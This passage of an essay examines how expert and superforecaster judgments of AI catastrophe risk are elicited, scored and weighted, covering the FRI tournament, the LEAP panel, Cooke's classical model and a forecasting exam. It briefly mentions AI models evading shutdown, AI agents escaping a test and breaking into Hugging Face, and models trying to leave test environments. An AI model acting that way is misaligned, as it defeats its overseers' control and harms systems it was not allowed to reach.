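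The tournament had 59 questions, many covering several dates, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on them. FRI offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and for written arguments that helped others forecast better. For later dates, it rewarded participants for predicting the other participants' answers.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and it counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), gives the median forecasts for AI.

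| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. The ratio is 37 for 2050 and 200 for 2030. Both groups thought extinction by 2030 very unlikely, but someone deciding about a training run this year would find their estimates proportionally further apart than the 2100 figures suggest.

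The disagreement was partly about how high existential risk is in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological threats and nuclear weapons. The median expert put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent.

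Different expectations about AI progress explain only some of the gap. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement must be about what AGI would do once it existed.

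Both groups nevertheless gave AI the largest share when FRI asked how they would divide an extra 10,000 dollars or 100 new researchers among the threats. Their disagreement about extinction therefore matters to an official deciding whether to stop a training run, but not to one deciding where to send the next grant.

### Why four months of argument changed so little

Karger and colleagues suggest that so few participants changed their minds because they behaved more like people looking for evidence of what they already believed than like ideal reasoners weighing faint clues. They also suggest that such people risk less embarrassment the later a forecast will be checked. The strongest believers in AI risk also expected other people's long-range estimates to be higher than those estimates actually were.

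The format may also have been to blame. Peter McCluskey, who was more worried about AI than most other superforecasters, complained that 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly. Another participant said that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Each team had about a dozen members, most of them identified only by anonymous usernames.

The experts were also not a random sample of their fields. Readers of FRI's announcement pointed out that 51 percent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. About 42 percent of the experts, but 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long worried about AI. McCluskey, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning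 among the experts he met, but he also had trouble persuading superforecasters that recent progress was more than the latest round of hype. People can therefore dismiss whichever group's estimates they disagree with, by blaming either who signed up as an expert or the superforecasters' ignorance of AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) then ran a smaller, more intensive exercise with 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. FRI reports that the worried group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. FRI's research director gives starting estimates of about 25 and 0.1 percent in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and he thinks they largely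 understood each other's arguments by the end.

They looked for "cruxes", questions with answers due by 2030 that would change somebody's mind about the long run. Learning the answer to the best one they found would close, on average, only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. One crux was whether an independent body such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would conclude that the leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The sceptics would raise their estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent if it did, but they gave that only about a 1 percent chance. That chance looks too low after AI agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face in 2026, though the incident alone would probably not settle the question.

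The two sides agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the worried group 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would outperform human thinking in at least 95 percent of economically relevant fields. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI at 30 percent and the worried group at 40 percent. Besides extinction, these outcomes included the loss of half the world's population along with a large fall in wellbeing. So the sceptics largely expected the danger to come later. That could justify either decades more research before anyone restricts AI or starting on precautions now because they take decades to develop.

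### Scores for predicting other people

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so FRI used "reciprocal scoring" for the distant dates. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the experts and the superforecasters, and the closest predictions scored best. The hope is that predicting what careful forecasters will conclude requires working out what is likely to happen. Hadshar cites evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds for long-range ones.

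Using reciprocal scores as the test of competence would have produced a panel far less worried about extinction from AI than either the superforecasters or the AI experts as a whole. The 16 superforecasters in the top fifth by reciprocal score put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088 percent, compared with 0.38 percent for all superforecasters. The five AI experts in the top fifth put it at 0.24 percent, compared with 3 percent for all AI experts.

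But people often assume that others think as they do. If most participants guessed somewhere between their own view and the group's, those who already agreed with the group would get the best scores, whether or not the group was right. Citizens therefore have good reason to suspect that this method rewards conformity. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts, but the superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting each other. They had an advantage there that has nothing to do with AI, because they are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

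### What the first 38 answers showed

Direct scores became available in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions (counting each date separately) whose answers were known by then. Those 38 questions were about AI progress, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

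Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own subjects were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. FRI measured this by the probability that each group had given to what actually happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
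|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These results can be turned into odds, as with Goldman's experts. The Olympiad result favours the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, or almost 4 to 1. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but this treats each group as a single forecaster and the results as independent. They weren't independent, because much the same advances in language models contributed to all of them. If they amount to one surprise, the odds are only between 2 and 4 to 1. That is still evidence that the experts understood the speed of AI progress better, but it doesn't show that they understand its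 dangers better.

The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air. Neither group was better at forecasting in general.

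Individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. This is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The formulas would be very poor tools for judging an unprecedented danger, because with no past AI catastrophe to extrapolate from, both would put the probability of one at zero. They would still score very well for as long as no catastrophe occurred.

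A sample of the educated public was 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant, placing it at about the 3rd percentile. Of all FRI's findings, this one best supports the epistocrats' case. But participants had months to think and discuss, which people answering a survey normally don't, so some of the gap may reflect effort rather than ability. A democracy also doesn't need the average voter to forecast benchmark scores, since elected officials can ask people who are good at it.

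The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, which is more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. Combining many forecasts therefore improves accuracy more than working out which group should be in charge. Even these medians, however, were no more accurate than trend extrapolation.

The most important finding for AI catastrophe is that short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to beliefs about long-run risk. FRI divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their views on the dangers by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the data cover all 169 participants, chance alone could easily produce a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so the analysis could have missed a weak link but probably not a strong one, at least for accuracy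 on questions like these. Keeping only the most accurate quarter of participants would have left the dispute over extinction roughly unchanged.

More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. If he does, the result will favour the experts by another 9 to 1, again on a question about the speed of progress.

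### How many dangers have to fail to happen

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent and another at 3 percent. If humanity survives, the first forecaster gave that outcome a probability of 0.9962 and the second gave it 0.97. The evidence favours the first by

0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.027

This is so close to 1 that nobody should change their mind because of it. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point without the arithmetic and adds that the participants were smart enough to realise it.

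More dangers would help, if there were enough of them. Suppose there are n independent dangers, that the two forecasters give each of them 0.38 and 3 percent, and that none of them happens. The evidence then favours the lower forecaster by 1.027 multiplied by itself n times. To reach odds of 20 to 1, roughly the standard many scientists would accept for a modest claim, n has to be

ln 20 / ln(0.9962 / 0.97) ≈ 112

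Humanity does not face 112 independent dangers comparable to AI. If it faced ten and none caused a catastrophe, that would give odds of only 1.3 to 1.

The test can also go wrong when the lower forecaster is right. With 112 dangers at 0.38 percent each, there is about a 35 percent chance that at least one will happen. A single such event would favor the higher forecaster by 3 to 0.38, or almost 8 to 1, and cancel the evidence from about 78 dangers that didn't happen.

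Using a different proper scoring rule would not avoid this problem, because the difference between two logarithmic scores is the logarithm of these odds. We learn more from events with higher probabilities, which is why we could learn something about forecasters from four AI results but not from a century without extinction. But those results would identify the better judge of catastrophe only if skill at forecasting AI results carried over to forecasting catastrophe, and the tournament has produced no evidence that it does.

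The figures of 0.38 and 3 percent are uncertain. Karger said in the interview that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. The public's estimates fell sharply when people answered in the form "1 in X", which supports his claim. One FRI employee expected a smaller effect among superforecasters and experts, who are more used to probabilities or have thought more about the subject. But even a hundredfold effect would be larger than the gap between the two groups.

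### A panel that forecasts every month

FRI's tournament collected people's views in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in 2025 and is due to run for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other specialists, superforecasters and the general public. Researchers can use these repeated surveys to see when people change their minds and compare the changes with events.

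The first waves showed that experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast this would happen. The forecasts were also easy to misread. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would later choose each as the closest match. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) first reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves. Readers pointed out the mistake in the comments on FRI's *Introducing LEAP*, and FRI corrected the report. The two quantities can be very different. For example, forecasters who all expect 30 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" may also be almost certain that most of the panel will choose something else.

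Some forecasts looked too cautious within months. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This was the same kind of error as in the 2022 tournament, although the panellists had three more years of evidence. Even people who trust forecasts can disagree about what the forecasters said. After a later wave asked when AI would beat superforecasters on FRI's own forecasting benchmark, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* said that FRI's summary left out important nuances in the full report. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

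By the spring of 2026, the gap between experts and superforecasters had narrowed. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert sees an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The definition is demanding, since the AI has to outdo the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If the panel does agree, the median expert expects it to do so around 2050 and the median superforecaster around 2047. In 2022, the superforecasters were more sceptical than the experts about progress.

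The same wave included a question about METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and one model had already reached that level. AI progress can therefore outpace both forecasters and the measurements needed to score their forecasts.

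### Should the best forecasters decide?

There is a good case for using forecasting scores in decisions about AI, because they are harder to fake than reputations. Earning one doesn't require a doctorate or the approval of senior scientists, and people who are often confidently wrong lose points in public. Clancy calls the tournament's forecasts the gold standard for estimating future biological catastrophes, and thinks anyone starting from different figures should have to say why. He argues that better forecasts are hard to produce, but doesn't claim that these are right.

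Governments also make forecasts that they don't write down. A minister who allows a training run without stating a probability has still assumed that the risk is low enough. If she has to state one, other people can argue with it. Karger compares risk estimates with the surveys of expected inflation that American economists have run since the 1960s.

Clancy's answer to whether faster scientific progress is worth the added danger of engineered viruses depends heavily on whose forecasts he uses. By his estimate, the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of his model, with the experts' figures, someone who values the future at more than a hundred years of present welfare should not speed science up. With the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth vastly more to justify the same caution. Clancy leans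 towards the superforecasters, but someone who leans towards the experts can use the same model to recommend the opposite policy.

Suppose a government gives the decision on large training runs to a panel of people with the highest forecasting scores. A citizen can accept that the scores are correct and honestly earned, and that the panel's members are better than she is at predicting the price of hydrogen. She can still object that nobody has shown they are better at judging whether AI will kill her. The government cannot dismiss this as ignorance or prejudice, because the best available study found no connection between the two kinds of judgment. It is hard to see what would disqualify her objection under Estlund's requirement.

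A citizen could object to the panel whether or not she is worried about AI. If it consists mostly of superforecasters, a worried citizen can point out that they gave the Olympiad result a 2.3 percent chance. If it consists mostly of experts, a less worried citizen can point to their links with effective altruism. Choosing another group of proven forecasters would not help either. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 6 percent in the summer of 2022, when the tournament's superforecasters put it at about 2 percent. A year later, Metaculus put it at about 15 percent. Combining all the tournament's forecasts would have a similar problem, because about three times as many superforecasters as AI experts answered the questions about AI. The superforecasters' median would dominate only because more of them signed up.

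Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent. After reading about the tournament, he lowered it to between 20 and 25 percent, still many times higher than either group's median. He found it hard to justify ignoring so many well-informed people, but he had seen some of their arguments and thought they were poor. He may be wrong to hold out, but he isn't being unreasonable, since the participants held out against each other's arguments for four months.

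The objection is much weaker if forecasters only advise. A legislature could ask a large group for probabilities and reasons, publish both, and let ministers explain why they did or didn't act on them. The reasons matter because, as Karger says, policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from people recruited online. The group could also forecast nearer events that bear on the decision, such as whether a model will pass a test for dangerous abilities within a year. Forecasters and citizens would soon learn whether those forecasts were right.

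## Cooke's method of weighting experts by test questions

Roger Cooke of the Delft University of Technology began publishing his "classical model" in 1987. It tests experts on questions from their own field, rather than on the broad mix of subjects used in forecasting tournaments, and weights each expert's opinion by their score. Cooke designed it for problems where data are too scarce for ordinary statistics. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) lists its uses, which include nuclear safety studies for the European Union and the US nuclear regulator, and decisions during the volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat between 1995 and 2018.

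The test consists of seed questions. The experts don't know the answers, but the examiner knows them or will soon find out. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, one seed question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. Each of the 48 experts gave three numbers: one that they thought the truth had a 5 percent chance of falling below, one with a 50 percent chance, and one with a 95 percent chance.

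### From answers to weights

The three numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges. If an expert's uncertainty is right, the true values should fall into these ranges 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time. Let p be these expected shares and s the shares that the examiner observes over N seed questions. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formula, which adds up the four ranges:

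T = 2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

The calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds T. Roughly, it is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

Suppose there are ten seed questions, and expert A's true values fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 into the four ranges. Then

T = 20 × [2 × 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45)] ≈ 0.89

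and the calibration score is about 0.83. Expert B's true values fall 3, 2, 2 and 3. B expected about one true value in ten to fall outside the outer limits, but six did. T is about 15, and the score is about 0.002.

Calibration alone would let people score well with vague answers. An expert whose ranges were so wide that all ten true values fell in the middle two, five in each, would still score 0.55. Cooke therefore adds a score for informativeness, which is the average over the questions of

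Σ p ln(p / r)

where r is the fraction of the question's whole scale that each range covers. The scale runs slightly beyond the most extreme value that any expert gave or that turned out to be true. If every scale runs from 0 to 100, and A always answers 20, 50 and 80 while B always answers 40, 50 and 60, A's informativeness is 0.23 and B's is 1.15.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that makes the combined forecast score best on the seed questions. A's product is 0.19 and B's is 0.002, so without a cut-off A gets 99 percent of the weight. B is five times as informative as A, but B's calibration score is about 460 times lower.

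Gaps this large between experts are normal. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, analysed 33 professional studies and found that the best expert's calibration score was, by geometric mean, 890,000 times the worst expert's. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi analysed a larger collection of studies with 530 experts, about three-quarters of whom did so badly that a statistician would reject the hypothesis that they were well calibrated.

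### Do the weights improve forecasts?

The simplest alternative is to give every expert the same weight. In 32 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, performance weights did better than equal weights on the seed questions, but this was an easy test because the same questions had set the performance weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that early comparisons judged the methods by Cooke's own product of scores, which may have favoured his weights.

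A fairer test uses some seed questions to set the weights and others to judge the forecasts. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) did a preliminary check of this kind on 14 studies, leaving out one question at a time. Performance weights did better in nine of the studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach on 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but the advantage disappeared when they extended the analysis to 40 studies.

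Cooke objects that testing his method by leaving out one question at a time is biased against it. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80 percent chance of landing heads, another gives it 20 percent, and the record shows equal numbers of heads and tails, so the experts deserve equal weight. If the analyst removes one tail from the record, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast gives tails a probability of only 32 percent. The analyst then scores this forecast on the removed tail. The objection is sound, but showing that this test understates the value of the weights doesn't show that they work.

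Colson and Cooke instead set the weights on 80 percent of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights did better in 42 of 49 studies, which would happen by luck about twice in ten million tries. Cooke co-wrote both papers, but the computer code came from another researcher, and the data are public.

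Weighting experts by performance mainly makes forecasts sharper. On the held-back questions, performance weighting was slightly less well calibrated than equal weighting, with an average calibration score of 0.43 compared with 0.54. It scored better overall because its forecasts were more informative. Doubling the informativeness score roughly halves the width of the range that an expert gives. Performance weighting also improved single best guesses. The median of the performance-weighted forecast was much closer to the truth than a plain average of the experts' own medians. The median of the equal-weighted forecast was also closer than that average, but by less.

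Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were only luck. For each panel, they randomly shuffled the answers to each question among the members a thousand times. If luck explained the differences, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95 percent of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts are better than others at stating their uncertainty, although the same analysis suggests that the members of about a fifth of the panels did not really differ.

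This evidence supports the method more than it supports any particular set of weights. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, the researchers calculated the weights for each of the 560 ways of leaving out three questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from 0% to 100% of the total, depending on which three questions were left out.

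### Honest answers and linked questions

Clemen also asked whether the method gives experts a reason to report their honest beliefs on each question. With few seed questions, it may not. An expert who knew all ten answers well enough to place them in the middle ranges would score 0.55 for calibration. By deliberately setting one range too high and another too low, the same expert could raise the score to 0.83. Colson and Cooke reply that the optimised weights reward honesty in the long run, as the number of questions grows, but most studies use only about ten.

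Calleo raises a problem that matters more for AI. The calibration formula assumes that the seed questions are independent, yet their answers often share a cause. If a global surge of violence surprises everyone, an expert who is wrong about terrorist attacks in one region will be wrong about them in the others too, and the formula counts one mistake many times. In Calleo's simulations with linked questions, up to 68 percent of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only 5 percent should have. In a real study of political violence, the 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 independent ones. Most of that study's panel still scored very badly after correcting for this, and in the simulations the corrected weights did not forecast better than the usual ones.

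If every pair of test questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, the whole set can't provide more information than about 15 independent questions, however many it contains. By the same formula, the limit is about seven if the correlation is at least 0.5.

### What colleagues think of an expert

Seed questions can also show whether reputation predicts accuracy. For *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. After brief introductions, each participant privately rated how well everyone, including themselves, would do on test questions. The participants then answered five to ten factual questions, discussed them, and answered again.

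People's ratings of themselves correlated strongly with their peers' ratings of them, with coefficients from 0.68 to 0.94, even in groups where most people had just met. Peers gave higher ratings to people with more years of experience.

The ratings predicted accuracy poorly. Burgman and colleagues correlated them with the size of each person's errors, so a negative figure means that better-regarded experts were closer to the truth. The correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it, and none was statistically significant. But nine of the twelve were negative, and their average was about −0.2. A correlation of that size would explain around 4 percent of the variation in accuracy, and workshops of 13 to 25 people are too small to detect it reliably. Status probably does predict accuracy slightly, though far less than the participants believed.

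After discussion, the group's average answer did about as well as that of its most highly regarded member, or better. That member did better in only one workshop, by a small margin.

Everyone in these workshops had relevant training, so the result does not show that experts are no better than laypeople. Cooke and another researcher gave technical questions to teachers and students at a training institution, and the teachers did significantly better on both calibration and informativeness. Credentials may therefore be a reasonable way to separate experts from novices but a bad way to rank experts, and the EU used them for both when it chose its panel.

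### Seed questions for AI catastrophe

To find seed questions, Cooke and colleagues suggest imagining the experiment that would settle the real question, then looking for similar experiments with unpublished results. Nobody can run an experiment on AI catastrophe, but seed questions could come from at least three sources.

- *Benchmark dates.* An examiner could ask when an AI model will first reach a given score on a test of programming. The answers are easy to check, but they measure the speed of progress, and in FRI's tournament short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to beliefs about long-run danger.
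- *Incident counts.* Experts could estimate how many security incidents AI companies will report in the next six months. This is closer to the danger, but the count also depends on what companies must report, so someone who understands reporting rules might beat someone who understands AI.
- *Evaluation results.* An examiner could ask in how many of 200 test runs a new model will try to leave its test environment, and then run the test. This is probably the best of the three, since escaping human control is part of what people fear.

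All three would have the problem Calleo describes. One unexpected advance in training methods could raise benchmark scores, incidents and escape attempts together, and an expert who didn't foresee it would look badly calibrated on all of them. A hundred AI questions might therefore test calibration no better than seven or eight independent ones.

A good score would be useful only if the skill carried over to judging catastrophic risks. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe existential risk as a field with "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Cooke's method has a milder version of this problem in every field, because analysts can rarely observe the quantities they want to know. Cooke and colleagues accept that their results might not extend to the real questions if the differences between experts came from circumstances specific to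 the seed questions. The result of their shuffling test makes that explanation less likely, but the test also uses only seed questions.

Researchers have used the method for at least one unprecedented event. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* describes a study in which the seed questions were about past changes in food prices and the real questions were about changes after Britain left the EU. Brexit was new, but it affected prices, which the experts had watched for years. Similarly, experts in nuclear studies have estimated how released material spreads through the air, which they can do without having seen the particular accident.

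Analysts can break down some AI dangers in this way. A criminal who uses an AI model to write malware still has to find a target and get past its defences, and security experts know how often each step fails. A loss of human control is much harder to break down, because nobody has observed most of the steps. It is also a yes-or-no event, so an expert can't give low, middle and high values for it. The analyst would have to replace it with measurable quantities, such as how long it takes people to notice that a model has broken its instructions, and the experts disagree about whether the problems these quantities measure would lead to catastrophe.

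### Panels on AI risk in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have begun to study AI risk using structured elicitation, meaning formal procedures for collecting and combining expert judgments. Most of these procedures are versions of the Delphi method, in which experts see a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a two-hour online workshop on how much AI models help people create malware. The experts worked in two small groups on five hacking exercises. For each, they had seven and a half minutes to read the material and write down a probability with reasons, five minutes to discuss, and two and a half minutes to revise. Everyone started from professional forecasters' estimate of a 25 percent chance that the attacker would succeed without AI. This shared starting point makes the answers easier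 to compare, but it also makes any agreement among them weaker evidence.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a similar procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts estimate each step of a risk model separately for AI systems of different abilities, give written reasons, discuss their disagreements and estimate again, without having to reach a consensus. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) includes a "recalibration" of the assessors, but in a different sense from Cooke's. The assessors compare their estimates to reduce extreme differences, which could increase agreement without improving accuracy.

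*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, who needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Burgman and colleagues' results suggest that such requirements do little to predict which of those admitted will be most accurate.

None of these human panels appears to have weighted its members by their answers to seed questions. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) doubted that formal elicitation would work well for AI, because few people understand both AI development and the area where the harm would occur, and their time is expensive. The paper calls calibration against known answers "a key unresolved challenge".

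Language models are easier to test than human experts because they can answer thousands of questions cheaply. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports an attempt to use a panel of language models to judge arguments that an AI system is safe. The researchers first tried the panel on forecasting questions with known answers, and it was better calibrated than the human forecasts on Metaculus. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's weights to language models that answer exam questions together. Their accuracy rose from 85.85 percent with five seed questions per subject to 87.42 percent with fifty. The seed questions and the real ones came from the same exam, so there was little doubt that skill would carry over.

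### Who chooses the questions

Like forecasting scores, seed questions let an unknown researcher outscore a famous one. But a citizen could still object to the choice of questions, as she could to the syllabus of an exam. On AI, this choice could decide the result. Cooke's method takes a weighted average of experts' forecasts, and an analyst could average probabilities the same way. If LeCun, at 0.01 percent, got 90 percent of the weight and Yampolskiy, at 99.9 percent, got the rest, the combined risk would be about 10 percent. With the weights reversed, it would be about 90 percent. Which man got more weight might depend on whether the questions were about the limits of current models or about surprising failures.

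The experts could choose the questions together before anyone answered them. In the 2018 ice-sheet study, agreeing on the best set took more time than writing the questions. Worried and unworried researchers might also be able to agree on questions about AI, since each side would presumably expect to do well on a fair set. But the ice-sheet weights show how much could depend on three questions that nobody thought important at the time. Even a citizen who accepted every question might reasonably refuse to be ruled by the expert who ranked first.

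Her objection is again weaker if the panel only advises. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, points out that policymakers can also ask experts to express uncertainty in ways other than probabilities. If policymakers want a probability, they could publish the performance-weighted and equal-weighted estimates side by side. A large gap between the two would show ministers that the answer depended heavily on the test.

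## A short exam for forecasting skill

A track record may be the best evidence of a forecaster's skill, but it takes time to build. In Telling the Future's article *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a superforecaster recalls that the Good Judgment Project, which first identified superforecasters, needed nine months to show who was skilled. It takes about 100 questions to tell skill from luck. The article describes a faster method, an exam that Mark Himmelstein and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) present in a preprint of the same name.

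The exam takes an hour and combines short puzzles with real forecasting questions. According to the preprint's abstract, the results explain 75 percent of the variance in people's forecasting accuracy, where 100 percent would mean that the exam predicted everyone's accuracy perfectly. Telling the Future gives a lower figure, more than 60 percent, and about 40 percent for the puzzles alone. Only the puzzles can be scored immediately, because the answers to the forecasting questions aren't known for a month or more.

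### Puzzles and predictions

In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) studied how well the puzzles work without the forecasting questions. In a pilot, they gave 170 people recruited on Facebook a set of cognitive tests that produced 20 scores. Some of the tests resemble parts of an intelligence test, such as completing a visual pattern, continuing a series of numbers, or knowing what words mean. Others measure how prone people are to particular mistakes. One of these tests for "denominator neglect", the tendency to judge a proportion by its top number and so to treat 9 in 100 as larger than 1 in 10. In another, people revise a probability when they receive new evidence.

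The same people then forecast 15 questions on economics, politics and popular entertainment. Merkle and colleagues chose questions that laypeople could understand. Each was about a quantity recorded over time, so there would always be an answer on the chosen date. Participants gave a range of values for each question, and a proper scoring rule penalized their errors.

People who did well on the puzzles had much lower penalties, with a correlation of −0.71. Eight months later, a second study with 1,194 people and 36 questions found a correlation of −0.67. The result was nearly the same when the researchers marked the new participants using only what they had learned about each test from the pilot. This matters for an entrance exam because an examiner has to mark candidates before seeing how well they forecast.

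A correlation of 0.67 is high for a psychological test, but predictions about individuals will still often be wrong. If both scores follow a bell curve, someone who beats 98 percent of people on the puzzles has only about an even chance of being in the top tenth of forecasters.

### How the exam chooses the next test

All the tests together take about 103 minutes. Adaptive testing shortens an exam by choosing each test based on how the person has done so far. An examiner learns little by giving a very hard test to someone who has already failed several easy ones, because that person will almost certainly fail it too.

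The researchers describe each person by one number, θ, for proficiency. An average person has a θ of 0, and someone one standard deviation better has a θ of 1. Each test has an easiness, β, and a discrimination, α, which measures how sharply the test separates stronger people from weaker ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, a person's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^−(β + αθ))

An easy test might have β = 2 and a hard one β = −2, both with α = 1. Someone with a θ of 2 should score 0.98 on the easy test and 0.5 on the hard one. A test is most informative when the expected score is near the middle, because the result is then hardest to predict. For pass-or-fail tests, the information is α² × expected score × (1 − expected score), so the hard test gives about fourteen times as much information about this person as the easy one. Because their tests give graded scores, Merkle and colleagues use a longer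 formula based on the same idea.

The exam then has four steps:

1. Everyone starts with the test that is most informative about an average person.
2. The examiner estimates the person's θ from all the tests so far.
3. The person takes whichever remaining test is most informative for that θ, or most informative per minute.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the time or the tests run out.

Merkle and colleagues simulated this procedure with the results of 146 people from the pilot. It began with the denominator neglect task, which takes two or three minutes and by itself had a correlation above 0.5 with forecasting accuracy. The correlation reached about 0.60 after half an hour and 0.67 after an hour, and the remaining half hour added almost nothing.

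However, the procedure chose the tests in much the same order for almost everyone. Dropping uninformative tests accounted for most of the time saved, and that doesn't require an adaptive exam. A fixed set of tests lasting about 17 minutes correlated at −0.61 with the forecasting penalty.

The tests are also better at finding bad forecasters than good ones, because most of them gave more information about people below the average than above it. The marking makes this worse, since anyone who beats the best score in the pilot gets the same mark as the person who set it. According to the preprint's abstract, two-thirds of known superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile on the full exam, so a third of them would fail if only the top quarter passed.

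### A base rate for something that has never happened

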